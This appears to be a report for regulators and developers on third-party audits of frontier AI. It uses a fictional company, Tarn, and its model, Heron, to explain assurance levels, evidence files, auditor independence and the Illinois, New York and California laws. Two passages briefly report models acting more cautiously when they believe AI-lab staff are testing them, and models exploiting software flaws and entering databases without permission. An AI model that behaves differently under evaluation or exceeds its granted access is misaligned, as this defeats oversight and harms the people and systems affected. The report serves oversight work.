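# Preparing for Third-Party Audits of AI Systems: Choosing Auditors and Documenting Safety Evidence for Regulators

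## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of the company that built the system examines whether the company's claims and practices meet stated criteria. The auditor reports its conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. Investors rely on audits of company accounts in the same way, and shoppers rely on independent tests of electrical goods. AI auditing is new, and debate about it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers hold most of the evidence about what the models can do and how well the protections work. Some of this evidence must stay confidential, since detailed results of weapons-related tests would help people who want to cause harm. An auditor allowed to see the evidence can check the developer's claims, so a regulator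 doesn't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

People in the field do not agree on terminology. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found them using "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for technical examinations and "assurance" for the wider job, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" for the wider job. So when a regulator hears that a model has passed an audit, that audit could have been two weeks of outside testing or months of reviewing the company's records.

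### Five activities that people call audits

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, has built Heron, an AI model with extensive knowledge of biology. Tarn publicly claims that a filter on Heron blocks 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. It also claims to test every version for dangerous abilities before release, with a safety officer who can refuse to sign off. How much should a regulator trust either claim?

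Tarn's own staff will already have looked into both through internal review, and nobody has better access than they do. Bogen ranks internal review lowest for independence but notes that it leaves a paper trail for others to follow later. The regulator gets Tarn's opinion of itself, written by people who may have had a launch deadline.

In an external evaluation, an outside laboratory gives Heron several hundred biology problems and scores the answers. The scores give the regulator evidence that Tarn did not produce, but they cover only the model, so they do not show whether the safety officer signed anything. They may not describe the product either, unless the laboratory can confirm that it tested the version on sale. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot see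 its workings.

Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true. A verifier could take the 99 percent figure, obtain Tarn's original test requests and scoring rules, and run the test again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this replication testing and reports that it often exposes coding errors, or scores that shift when somebody rewords a question. If the figure holds up, the regulator knows that the filter stopped 99 percent of the requests in Tarn's test. But if Tarn wrote them all in plain English, and a real attacker would spread harmless-looking fragments over five accounts, the figure is nearly useless for judging whether the filter would stop that attacker.

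An audit against criteria tests Tarn's second claim. The auditor uses Tarn's release rules as the criteria, reads the records for, say, nine releases, interviews the safety officer, and finds that in one case the tests finished four days after launch. The report concludes that Tarn followed its rules with that exception. This is a conclusion about the company's conduct, but it can be no better than the criteria. If Tarn's rules set the danger threshold so high that no model could plausibly reach it, Tarn passes. This is a practical concern, since Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' frameworks often set very high levels for unacceptable risk, and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague.

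Certification is narrower and easier to interpret. An authorised body certifies that a product or management system meets a named standard. Tarn might hold a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The regulator could infer from it that Tarn manages its security in a recognised way, but not whether Heron helps anyone grow a pathogen. Even on security the certificate leaves gaps, because checks on AI-specific matters, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), are much less developed than ordinary security auditing.

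In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck divides the field differently, into generating facts and analysing evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator, generates facts when it tests models for dangerous abilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ, and criticises Brundage and colleagues for not separating them. The criticism has some merit for anyone choosing an auditor, because a team that is very good at breaking Heron's filter may be bad at reviewing release records. But an auditor who cannot commission any tests has to rely on the facts Tarn provides. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in specialist subcontractors, which would partly address Buck's concern.

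### The parts of an audit

Accountants examine things other than financial statements under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Most of its vocabulary carries over to Heron. Tarn is the "responsible party", the auditor is the "practitioner", and the regulator and the public are the "intended users", for whose benefit the audit is done. The "engaging party" is whoever hires the auditor, which in AI is usually the developer again.

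The criteria are the benchmarks for the audit, which can be a law, a published standard, or Tarn's own rules. Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is of good quality. The auditor looks for misstatements, which are differences between what Tarn reported and what it would have reported if it had applied the criteria properly. These include omissions and honest mistakes. A misstatement or a departure from the rules is material when it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the audit.

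An audit's scope deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Brundage and colleagues describe an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about what they examined but wrong about the company. For example, the auditor might examine the public version of Heron while Tarn's engineers use an internal version with no filter, or Tarn might loosen the filter a month after the auditor leaves. In either case, the finding would still be true of what the auditor examined, but it wouldn't address the risk people care about.

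For that reason they want the published report to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, along with the scope, level of assurance, reasoning and any recommended repairs. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted copy. If Tarn withholds records and the gap is too serious for a qualified conclusion to cover, the IAASB requires the practitioner to give no conclusion or to resign where the law allows it.

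### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the confidence an audit gives the people who rely on it. The IAASB recognises two grades. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive conclusion: "In our opinion, Tarn tested Heron before each release, as its rules require." For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that Tarn failed to test Heron before each release."

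A hurried reader will take both sentences as a pass. The auditor could write the negative one after talking to the safety officer and looking at three of the nine releases. To write the positive one, the auditor would need to test whether the sign-offs were genuine and whether the test logs are dated before the launches. Limited assurance has some value, since the IAASB insists that it raise users' confidence by something "clearly more than inconsequential". But it only reports that the auditor noticed no failure, so a regulator who needs to know that something happened should not accept it.

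Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Financial auditors have struggled for years with an "expectations gap", the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud. For AI, Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-level scale called the AI Assurance Levels, and they expect the lower levels to catch errors more readily than deliberate deception.

### Why it matters who pays

Auditor independence is freedom from financial, organisational and personal ties that could sway the conclusion. The most obvious tie is money, since in financial auditing the company under examination normally pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can follow when an auditor draws most of its revenue from a few large clients. There are few frontier AI developers, so an audit firm that specialises in them will almost inevitably depend on a few clients,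 and losing any one will hurt it.

Insurers could pay instead, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research without endorsing any of them. Anthropic has proposed that large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them (presumably apart from the fee). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it has also proposed a rating and assignment system to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Assignment looks like the more important part, because a fee does much less harm when the payer cannot choose who receives it.

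Even an evaluator funded by charitable grants instead of developer fees depends on the developer for future access, which is a reason to soften a harsh finding. Friendly relations with the developer's staff can also make an auditor less critical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embed outside evaluators in the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Jacek Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that auditors with a badge, a desk and Friday drinks become part of the company and find it hard to criticise. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to see how to provide that access without risking their independence. A decent test of any arrangement is to ask, as Bogen does,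 whether the developer controls which systems the auditor examines, what it may ask and what it may publish.

### What the developer already has

Most developers already have some safety documentation. Tarn will probably have a safety framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. It will have a system card, the document published with Heron to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It will also have the evaluation logs behind the card, with the questions, answers and scores, and incident records of what went wrong and what Tarn did about it. The published documents can run to hundreds of pages, but length is a poor guide to completeness. Amodei wrote of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out as the important concession. An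 auditor therefore wants the underlying records in an evidence file, an indexed set in which each record is linked to the claim it supports.

The auditor will also ask about internal controls, which are the procedures and named responsibilities a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules. At Tarn, a control might be release software that blocks a new version of Heron until the safety officer has entered an approval. If the auditor tests this control and finds that nobody can bypass it, checking a sample of releases may be enough. If approval depends on someone remembering to send an email, the auditor should check all nine releases.

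A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tarn's safety case might claim that selling Heron through its website gives a novice no real help towards a biological weapon. It would then list the reasons (Heron fails at the hard laboratory steps, the filter catches most attempts, and Tarn closes abusive accounts within a day), with a record to support each, followed by the assumptions, such as that nobody steals the weights. This layout makes a weak step easier to find. The Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers to look for faults such as favourable results picked from a mixed set, or a failure to find danger presented as proof that there is none.

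The records in the file are evidence about different things, and one sort cannot stand in for another.

*Evidence about the model* concerns what Heron can do, and tends to do, with its protections off. It comes from tests, which are hard to build well and whose results may depend on who runs them. According to Krywko, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effect was small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with AI laboratory staff, so a test run by obvious insiders may make a model look safer than it is with other users.

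*Evidence about safeguards* covers the filter, account monitoring and the security around the weights. Collecting it requires different working conditions from measuring Heron's abilities, where an evaluator wants to ask unlimited questions without interference. To learn whether Tarn catches abusive customers, the evaluator has to look like any other customer, because special treatment would spoil the test.

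*Evidence about the organisation* covers who makes decisions, how they respond to bad results, and whether practice matches policy. Auditors get it from decision records, incident files and interviews. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware as a separate subject, since an unannounced training run would show up in a company's chip use.

A dangerous model may be acceptable if it has strong safeguards. But even a good filter gives no protection once a thief has copied the weights and runs Heron without it, and an auditor can't learn from a biology test score that managers overrule the safety officer's refusals. Even so, outside assessments have mostly focused on models. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

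### Why outside checks became a live demand in 2026

AI dangers that had been hypothetical began to appear in incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) records that models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into external databases without permission. California already had a law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and Illinois became the first state to require annual safety audits. On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to confirm that it had. Three days later, OpenAI backed parts of a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies, the first time it had supported a federal mandate of that kind (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).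 The auditing trade still had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, and *Going pro* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) had described it as fragmented and largely ad hoc. By early December, leading American AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

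## Illinois: the first US law to require annual safety audits

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315). Unlike similar laws in California and New York, it requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state House passed the bill unanimously, only five senators voted against it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The bill became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

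Section 10(d), a short subsection, contains almost all of the law's audit provisions. Law firms published summaries of it within days, but some differ from the text in ways that would change what a developer prepares.

### Who needs an audit, and when

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that train, or start to train, a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, so it can turn a model a company already sells into a frontier model.

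Suppose Tarn, the fictional maker of the Heron model, took in $600 million in 2027 and trained Heron to just below the 10^26 threshold. On March 1, 2028, it begins further training that will take the total past that threshold. On the safest reading of the definition, Tarn qualifies that day. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. For Tarn, that date is May 30. A company that qualified on or before October 3, 2027 comes under the duty on January 1.

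The 90 days apply only to the audit. Tarn needs a safety framework on its website, and in force, from March 1.

| Date | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The Act takes effect. Tarn is still too small to be a large frontier developer. | Section 99 |
| March 1, 2028 | Tarn qualifies. It needs a published framework, and a disclosure statement on file with the state. | Sections 10(a) and 18 |
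| May 30, 2028 | The audit duty begins. | Section 10(d) |
| July 17, 2028 | Tarn releases the upgraded Heron, together with a transparency report. | Section 10(c) |
| September 15, 2028 | Tarn receives the auditor's report. | Tarn's contract with the auditor |
| October 15, 2028 | Last day to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send the redacted report to the state. | Section 10(d)(4) |
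| May 30, 2029 | Cautious date for having hired an auditor for the second year. | Section 10(d), "annually" |

Under the text of the Act, only the framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028. The transparency reports, the incident reports and the ban on misleading statements have no later start date, so they take effect with the Act in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Dougherty both instead give January 1, 2028 as the starting date for the whole law.

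The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Tarn must "annually retain" an auditor, but the 30 days for publication start only when Tarn receives the report. A developer could therefore hire an auditor in December and not receive the findings until the following autumn. A developer that wants to prevent this delay could set a delivery date in the contract.

### Who may do the audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has worked with safety researchers on contract could therefore qualify, and so could a lead auditor who brings in specialists, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This is looser than the summary by Levi and colleagues, which says the auditor must have the technical expertise. The looser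 requirement makes sense while so few firms can both run a formal audit and test a model. The Act sets up no register of approved auditors, so Tarn has to judge competence itself and should keep a record of how it did so in case the Attorney General later asks.

Tarn may not hire an auditor that has a financial interest in Tarn, such as a firm that owns Tarn shares, or one in which Tarn has a financial interest. It may pay the auditor a fee, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report.

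The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", however, so some cases are unclear. For example, the audit firm might also sell Tarn $4 million of consulting a year. The Act allows payment for services, but these fees give the firm an obvious reason to keep Tarn happy. A careful developer would treat the consulting as disqualifying, since anyone reading the report will. The Act also lets Tarn choose its own auditor and rehire the same one every year, so Tarn can shop for a lenient firm. The Act relies on disclosure to expose personal ties.

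### What the auditor may see

Tarn must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything Tarn has published under the Act. For example, if Tarn redacted a test score in its transparency report, the auditor can read the score.

In return, Tarn may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can ban note-taking, stop the auditor from copying or removing documents, and require the auditor to read them in Tarn's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Some of these rules are clearly necessary, because a detailed account of how Heron fails at pathogen work should not be kept on an auditor's laptop.

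They can also seriously weaken an audit. Auditors usually keep working papers so that they can defend their conclusions later, and an auditor who can't take notes will have none. A workable compromise is to let the auditor write freely and lock the papers in a room on Tarn's premises that only the auditor can open. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling such protocols well in advance and putting them in the auditor's contract. The contract should also establish who decides what is "reasonably necessary" when Tarn and the auditor disagree, which the Act leaves open. It should cover access to staff and to the model as well, because the Act mentions only "materials", and an auditor who can't interview the safety officer or run a test on Heron has to take much of the paperwork on trust.

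### What the report must contain

Section 10(d) has seven required contents for the report:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the reasons for it, and recommendations for doing better;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its commitments and given them the power to do so;
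4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer can be fined for publishing a document that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, so Tarn bears the risk if the auditor forgets the fifth item. Tarn would be wise to copy the list into the contract.

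The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means all of Section 10 and nothing else. Section 10 contains the framework, its yearly review, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk that go to the state every three months, and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Summaries of the Act are least accurate about this scope. Levi and colleagues, Cooley and Latham & Watkins make it too broad by describing an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) makes it too narrow by limiting the audit to the framework requirements.

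The audit does not cover Section 15, on incident reporting. Under that section, a developer has 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. If Tarn takes ten days to tell the state, the auditor has no duty to check for the delay. Tarn can bring incident reporting into the audit by writing the deadline into its framework, which must already describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents. Tarn must comply with its framework, so if the framework promises a report to the state within 72 hours, a ten-day delay breaches Section 10 and the auditor should record it.

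The Act also does not specify the level of assurance. An auditor who certifies that Tarn "has substantially complied" appears to give a positive conclusion, which in ordinary auditing would require the more extensive work of reasonable assurance. But the Act does not rule out an auditor signing after only a few days of reading. A regulator should read the sixth item first, because a superficial audit will be easiest to detect there.

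### What happens to the report

Tarn must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

Tarn may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It may not redact material because it is embarrassing, or because it is "confidential business information", even though that is a ground for restricting the auditor. Tarn would therefore find it hard to honestly justify redacting a finding that managers ignored the safety officer in May.

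The state may see no more of the audit report than the public does. Cooley's summary says developers provide "the audit report" to the two offices, but the law's text entitles the offices only to the redacted copy and, on request, to the report subject to the same permitted redactions. If the offices do obtain an unredacted report or the auditor's working papers, Section 15 exempts those documents from freedom-of-information requests. The legislators therefore evidently expected the state to obtain them sometimes, presumably during an investigation or a lawsuit, but Section 10(d) provides no routine way to do so. This is a real weakness in a law meant to spare regulators from taking the developer's word, because the developer decides what to redact and the regulator can't readily check whether it had good reason.

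Tarn must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Because "a frontier model" could mean any frontier model, not just the one audited, the safe course is to keep every report until five years after Tarn withdraws its last frontier model.

The Act doesn't require the developer to fix the problems an auditor finds, or the state to respond to them. Under Section 25, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers.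 For the smallest of them, with revenue just above $500 million, a first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Developers may well worry more about customers and investors reading the published report.

### An evidence file for Heron

Section 10(a) lists ten topics that every framework must address, and these make a convenient index for the evidence file. The Act lets the developer choose the records. A file for Heron might look like this.

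| Framework topic | Records in the file | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of national, international and industry standards | A list of the standards Tarn adopted or rejected, with reasons | Whether Tarn follows the standards it names |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Threshold definitions with their edit history; test plans; raw test logs | Whether Tarn set the threshold before it saw the results |
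| 3. Mitigations | Filter settings for each release; results of attacks on the filter | Whether the required safeguard was running on the product |
| 4. Review before release or wide internal use | Meeting papers, minutes, signed approvals | Whether approval came first, and who dissented |
| 5. Use of outside assessors | Contracts, the assessors' full reports, Tarn's replies | Whether Tarn kept the unfavourable reports |
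| 6. Updates to the framework | Change log, published justifications, the rule for what counts as a substantial change to a model | Whether each material change went online within 30 days |
| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Access lists, access logs, reports of simulated break-ins | Whether former staff still have access |
| 8. Safety incidents | Written procedure; a register that includes events Tarn judged too minor to report | Whether Tarn applied its own definitions |
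| 9. Internal governance | Job descriptions, board papers, internal audit reports | Whether the named people did the named work |
| 10. Risks from internal use | A list of internal uses, monitoring logs, the summaries sent to the state | Whether the summaries match the logs |

Because Section 10 also bans misleading statements, the file needs an eleventh part, which developers may overlook. This part lists what the company has said publicly about catastrophic risk in press releases, interviews and testimony, with the support for each statement. If a chief executive says on a podcast that Heron "can't help anyone make a weapon," that is a claim for the auditor to check.

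An index is useful only if the auditor can trace a claim to the underlying evidence. For example, the auditor might check the statement in Tarn's transparency report of July 17, 2028 that the upgraded Heron is below the company's threshold for dangerous biological ability.

Tarn's framework uses 200 descriptions of failed laboratory procedures. If Heron, with its filter off, can correctly diagnose more than 40 percent of them, Tarn must add stricter safeguards before release. The edit history shows that Tarn set this threshold on February 20. If someone had raised it from 30 to 40 percent in July, the auditor's report would be very different.

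On July 3, Tarn's testers ran build 7.2 of Heron on all 200 problems, and it solved 62, or 31 percent. The test log contains the questions, the answers, the scoring rules and the build number, so the auditor can rescore a sample.

In the decision minutes for the July 7 release meeting, an engineer objects that the testers gave Heron one attempt at each problem, while a real user would keep trying. The committee orders a second run with ten attempts. On July 10, Heron solves 74 problems, or 37 percent, which is still under the threshold. The minutes of a short second meeting show that the committee noticed how close Heron had come to the threshold.

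On July 14, the safety officer approves build 7.2 in the release software, and the product goes on sale three days later. The auditor compares the approved build number with the one in the release record. If the record shows 7.3, the officer approved a different model from the one on sale, and Tarn has to produce its rule on which changes require a new test (topic 6 in the file) and show that it applied the rule.

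If the numbers match, Tarn has complied with its framework, but the auditor may still have work to do. A score of 37 percent on 200 problems has a margin of error of about seven points either way, if the problems are a fair sample of the work. Heron's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 44 percent, and Tarn's framework has no rule for a result that close to the threshold. This gap belongs among the recommendations because it isn't a deviation, and an auditor without technical help would probably miss it. The auditor should also check what Tarn published. If the transparency report includes the 31 percent score but omits the 37 percent one, its summary of results may be misleading even though Heron passed both times.

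### Rehearsing with internal auditors

Item 3 of the report, the assessment of internal controls, is the hardest to prepare for at short notice because a company can't produce six months of evidence that a procedure worked if nobody followed it during that time. Finding a missing test log, by contrast, can take just an afternoon.

Many large companies have an internal audit team for this purpose. Its members test the company's controls and report to the board or a board committee, not to the managers whose work they inspect. Latham & Watkins suggests that an AI developer's controls might include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, a written procedure for escalating incidents, regular checks on compliance with the framework, and rules for changing it.

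Tarn's internal auditors could begin by marking every promise in the framework. Each promise needs an owner, a control to make sure it is kept, and a record that it was. Some promises will have no owner, usually because someone wrote them for the public without telling the engineers.

Next they test the controls. They check whether each one would work if everyone followed it, and then whether everyone does. Tarn's release software is supposed to block any version without the safety officer's approval. An internal auditor tries to release a dummy version, and the software blocks it. Then she checks the list of administrators and finds two senior engineers who can override the block without leaving a record. Tarn removes one of them from the list, makes the software log every override by the other, and repeats the test a month later. When the outside auditor arrives, the file contains dated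 records of the fault, the repair and the retest, which are much better evidence of a working system than an untested control would be.

Assessing the "empowerment" of senior personnel, which the Act refers to, takes more judgment. Internal auditors can check whether the safety officer has a budget and can reach the board without going through the chief executive. They can also look for releases the officer refused and examine what happened next. If there are none, they can ask about releases the officer questioned.

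Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. For Tarn, the best time would be the autumn of 2027, which leaves several months for repaired controls to build up a history. The outside auditor will still have to test the controls independently. The people who designed a control should not test it.

### Objections to the audit duty

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from accountancy, where it refers to rules the profession has built up over decades. Hardly any such rules exist for AI safety. Dougherty reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to a legislative committee in May that Illinois would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them.

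Linero is right about part of an auditor's job. Standards for how to conduct an audit do exist, such as the IAASB's ISAE 3000, which an auditor of Heron could already follow. But AI safety lacks agreed criteria for good practice. That hardly matters for much of Section 10, because the criteria are the Act itself and the developer's own framework. Two honest auditors should agree on whether Tarn published its revised framework within 30 days and whether the test came before the launch. They might well disagree about whether Tarn's safety officer has enough power, and since Tarn chooses between them, the more forgiving auditor has an advantage.

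"Substantially complied" raises a similar difficulty because the Act defines neither that phrase nor "material deviation". If Tarn tested eight of nine releases on time and the ninth four days after launch, one auditor could report substantial compliance with a small lapse, while another could disagree on the grounds that only the ninth release mattered. Financial auditors also decide what is material case by case, and the Act reduces the problem by requiring the auditor to describe and explain material deviations, so readers who disagree with the verdict can still use the facts. However, an auditor may leave out a deviation it considers immaterial. Tarn and its auditor can limit that risk by writing down beforehand what they will treat as material (such as any release without a completed test) and publishing the list with the report.

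The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may serve as evidence in investigations, enforcement actions and litigation. The text of the Act supports this concern. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so a frank list of material deviations can amount to a signed list of violations posted on the developer's website. The good-faith exception protects mistaken statements but not breaches of the framework. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so someone injured by Heron could bring an ordinary negligence claim and quote the audit. The freedom-of-information exemption would not necessarily keep the audit out of such a case, since it covers requests for public records, not what a court can order a company to produce.

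Cooley therefore advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of evidence if it made them to get legal advice. Privilege has limited use here. Tarn can't make the audit report privileged, because it has to publish it. Copying a lawyer in on test logs and minutes doesn't make them privileged either. If Tarn shows its lawyers' advice to the outside auditor, it may well lose the protection for that advice, because US courts have generally held that disclosure to an outside auditor gives up attorney-client privilege. Tarn can reasonably record what it tested, decided and repaired in the evidence file, and keep its lawyers' opinions on whether a lapse broke the law out of that file.

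If lawyers commission a trial audit in order to give legal advice, Tarn has a better chance of keeping the results private, but it can't easily use them to show the outside auditor how well it finds and fixes its own faults. For most lapses, being able to show the auditor seems more valuable than privacy. The penalties depend on severity, and a fault that Tarn found and repaired in March looks much less severe than the same fault discovered by an outsider in August. Hiding a fault doesn't undo the violation, and a public claim of full compliance would add a second one. Cooley itself lists early discovery of weaknesses and a lower risk of regulatory inquiries among the benefits of an audit.

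The fear of creating evidence could also do harm earlier, when companies write their frameworks, because they may promise less if every broken promise is a potential violation. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework to the letter, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. The Act sets no threshold of its own for dangerous abilities and doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the developer's thresholds are adequate. It does require a public justification for every material change to a framework. California and New York also require published frameworks, so anyone who compares versions will be able to see whether a company weakened its promises before the first Illinois audit. Wisor wants outside experts to judge the risks of the models and whether they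 are ready for release. Until a law provides for that, a finding that a developer "substantially complied" means that it kept its promises, and the regulator still has to read the framework to see what those promises were.

### New York's law and the federal alternative

New York nearly required such audits first. Its RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send annual reports to the state's Attorney General, but legislators removed the requirement by amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ten framework topics, size thresholds, maximum penalties and effective date (January 1, 2027) as the Illinois law. It does not require an audit, although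 Dougherty writes that it requires a single one when a company first qualifies. Tarn could use one evidence file for both states, but New York would not require an independent auditor to review it. That might change, since a new office in the state's financial services department can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

A federal regime could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Under Section 17, the Illinois agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet three conditions, and a developer can then declare that it will comply with one of those instead. The federal rules must require incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to that of Illinois, although the reports need not go to Illinois. They must also aim to control catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require independent audits. The California and New York laws have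 no such audit condition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's clause also lets federal rules replace only the duty to report incidents.

A qualifying federal audit must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its critical safety incident reporting. Illinois therefore requires more of a federal audit than of its own, which leaves out Section 15. A developer that opts to follow a federal standard but fails to meet it violates the Illinois Act, and the Illinois Attorney General can sue. There is no obvious federal candidate so far. Latham & Watkins points to President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, but the firm expects that a federal framework would have to add audit, incident-reporting and risk-assessment requirements to qualify.

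## California: deciding who may call themselves an AI auditor

California regulated frontier developers before Illinois did, but it did not require them to undergo third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that used no third-party evaluators can report that and still comply.

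If Tarn skips a test it promised in its framework, it breaks SB 53, and the state's Attorney General can sue. But no outsider has the job of comparing Tarn's test logs with its promises, so the Attorney General has to learn of the breach from an employee who speaks up, an incident too serious to hide, or Tarn's own statements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may only ever enforce the law against fairly egregious violations.

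Legislators had tried to require audits. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made them mandatory, as Lawfare recounts. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, but that clause was removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists other California bills that lost their audit clauses, including one on companion chatbots and one on bias in health care. It cites as a likely explanation a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how they are held accountable for bad work.

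That is a generous reading of the letter, since a company that wants to avoid an audit has an incentive to say that nobody is fit to perform one. But the rules were missing, and on September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to supply them. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 sets up a register that auditors must join before they can sell certain audits. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

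### SB 813: a state designation for expert auditors

Under SB 813, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules. The law sets no date for the first designation, so a developer that needs an auditor in early 2028 may not find an IVO.

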